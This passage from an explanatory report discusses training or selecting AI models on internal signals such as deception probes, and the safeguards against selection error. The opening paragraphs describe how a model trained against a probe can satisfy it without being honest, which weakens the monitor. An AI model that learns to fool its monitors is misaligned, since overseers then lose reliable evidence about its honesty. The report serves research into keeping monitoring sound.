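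For alignment, the dispute is about training on signals such as probes for deception. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final outputs and never on what interpretability methods reveal, and called the alternative "the most forbidden technique". The argument is that a monitor is valuable as independent evidence. A probe that detects no deception gives some reason to trust a model that never trained against it, but much less reason if training rewarded the model for satisfying the probe, because a model can do that without being honest.

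Others think a complete ban would rule out a useful training signal. Human graders and automatic tests assess only the answer, so they may reward a confident falsehood over an honest admission of doubt. A signal from inside the model might distinguish the two. The interpretability company Goodfire reported in 2026 that using such signals as rewards made a Gemma model 58% less likely to make up facts, with no loss on standard benchmarks. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used a lie detector to help label training data, and the resulting models were honest when the detector was accurate enough. But training against an internal detector can make the detector less accurate without removing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

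Some methods use internal directions in training without rewarding the model for a good reading. Runjin Chen's team added the persona vector for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning. After they removed the vector, the finished model showed less of that trait, apparently because the added vector meant the training data no longer had to push the model in that direction. This puts less direct pressure on the reading than rewarding it would, but it still changes how the model represents the trait, so a team would have to check the monitor again afterwards.

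The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A signal used to improve a model may no longer be fit for monitoring it, so a developer could reasonably train on one probe and keep another out of training, provided the two don't fail together. Another compromise is to compute the reward on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training can then affect the measurement only through the text given to the copy, which makes the setup more like an ordinary reward model.

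### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is to keep a second statistic out of the selection, but this offers limited protection. Suppose the second statistic also has a correlation of 0.5 with capability, and its errors are independent of the first statistic's. The winner of the best-of-twenty choice will average 0.47 on the second statistic, compared with 0 if its high score on the first had nothing to do with capability. Individual readings scatter by almost one standard deviation, so the second statistic can't confirm any single choice, and a team would have to average over dozens of choices to tell the two situations apart.

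If the errors are not independent, the second statistic may offer no protection. Arputharaj and colleagues found that two of their statistics, one measuring how clustered the activations are and the other how evenly they spread, had a rank correlation of at least 0.998 in magnitude on every dataset. A team that selected on one and held out the other would learn almost nothing more from the second. Effective rank and the participation ratio carry a similar risk, because both are computed from the same eigenvalues.

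Limiting the number of candidates helps most when faults are rare but extreme. In the table with 1% faulty runs, the best number of candidates was around 20, and adding more made the expected result worse. But the best number depends on the fault rate, which a team usually doesn't know. The count should also include every layer, formula and set of prompts the team tried before settling on one, since choosing among statistics is also selection. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests, roughly, that a statistic supported by more behavioural data can be used for more selection, but that the limit rises very slowly as the data grows.

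Behavioural checks are the strongest safeguard, and they don't require testing every candidate. In the jointly normal example, a team could use the statistic to shortlist 5 of the 20 models, then run an accurate behavioural test on those five and keep the best:

| Procedure | Models tested | Expected capability of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest statistic | 0 | 0.93 |
| Test 5 chosen at random | 5 | 1.16 |
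| Test the 5 with the highest statistic | 5 | 1.65 |
| Test all 20 | 20 | 1.87 |

Testing just five random models beats relying on the statistic alone. The shortlist recovers nearly 90% of the possible gain with a quarter of the testing, and the test would expose a faulty run unless the test itself depends on the same fault. Nghiem and colleagues likewise recommend using their trait alarm to decide which checkpoints to test.

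Recalibration means measuring behaviour again and refitting the relationship. Gao and colleagues estimate what this is worth for reward models. If a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a fresh reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta d\ln k,$$

provided that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage and the distances add up. Four stages would add about $1.4\,\beta d$. The improvement comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, so recalibration reduces the damage from unfamiliar answers but leaves the regressional part untouched. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate with repeated training.

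Recalibrating an activation statistic only on the models that survive selection is inefficient. If selection cuts the correlation from 0.7 to 0.44, an observed correlation of 0.44 needs about 21 independent models to reach significance at the 5% level, compared with 9 for a correlation of 0.7. The survivors also provide no evidence about what a low value means. Keeping and testing a few randomly chosen candidates alongside the survivors would be better, because it preserves the full range of the statistic, though it requires some extra testing.
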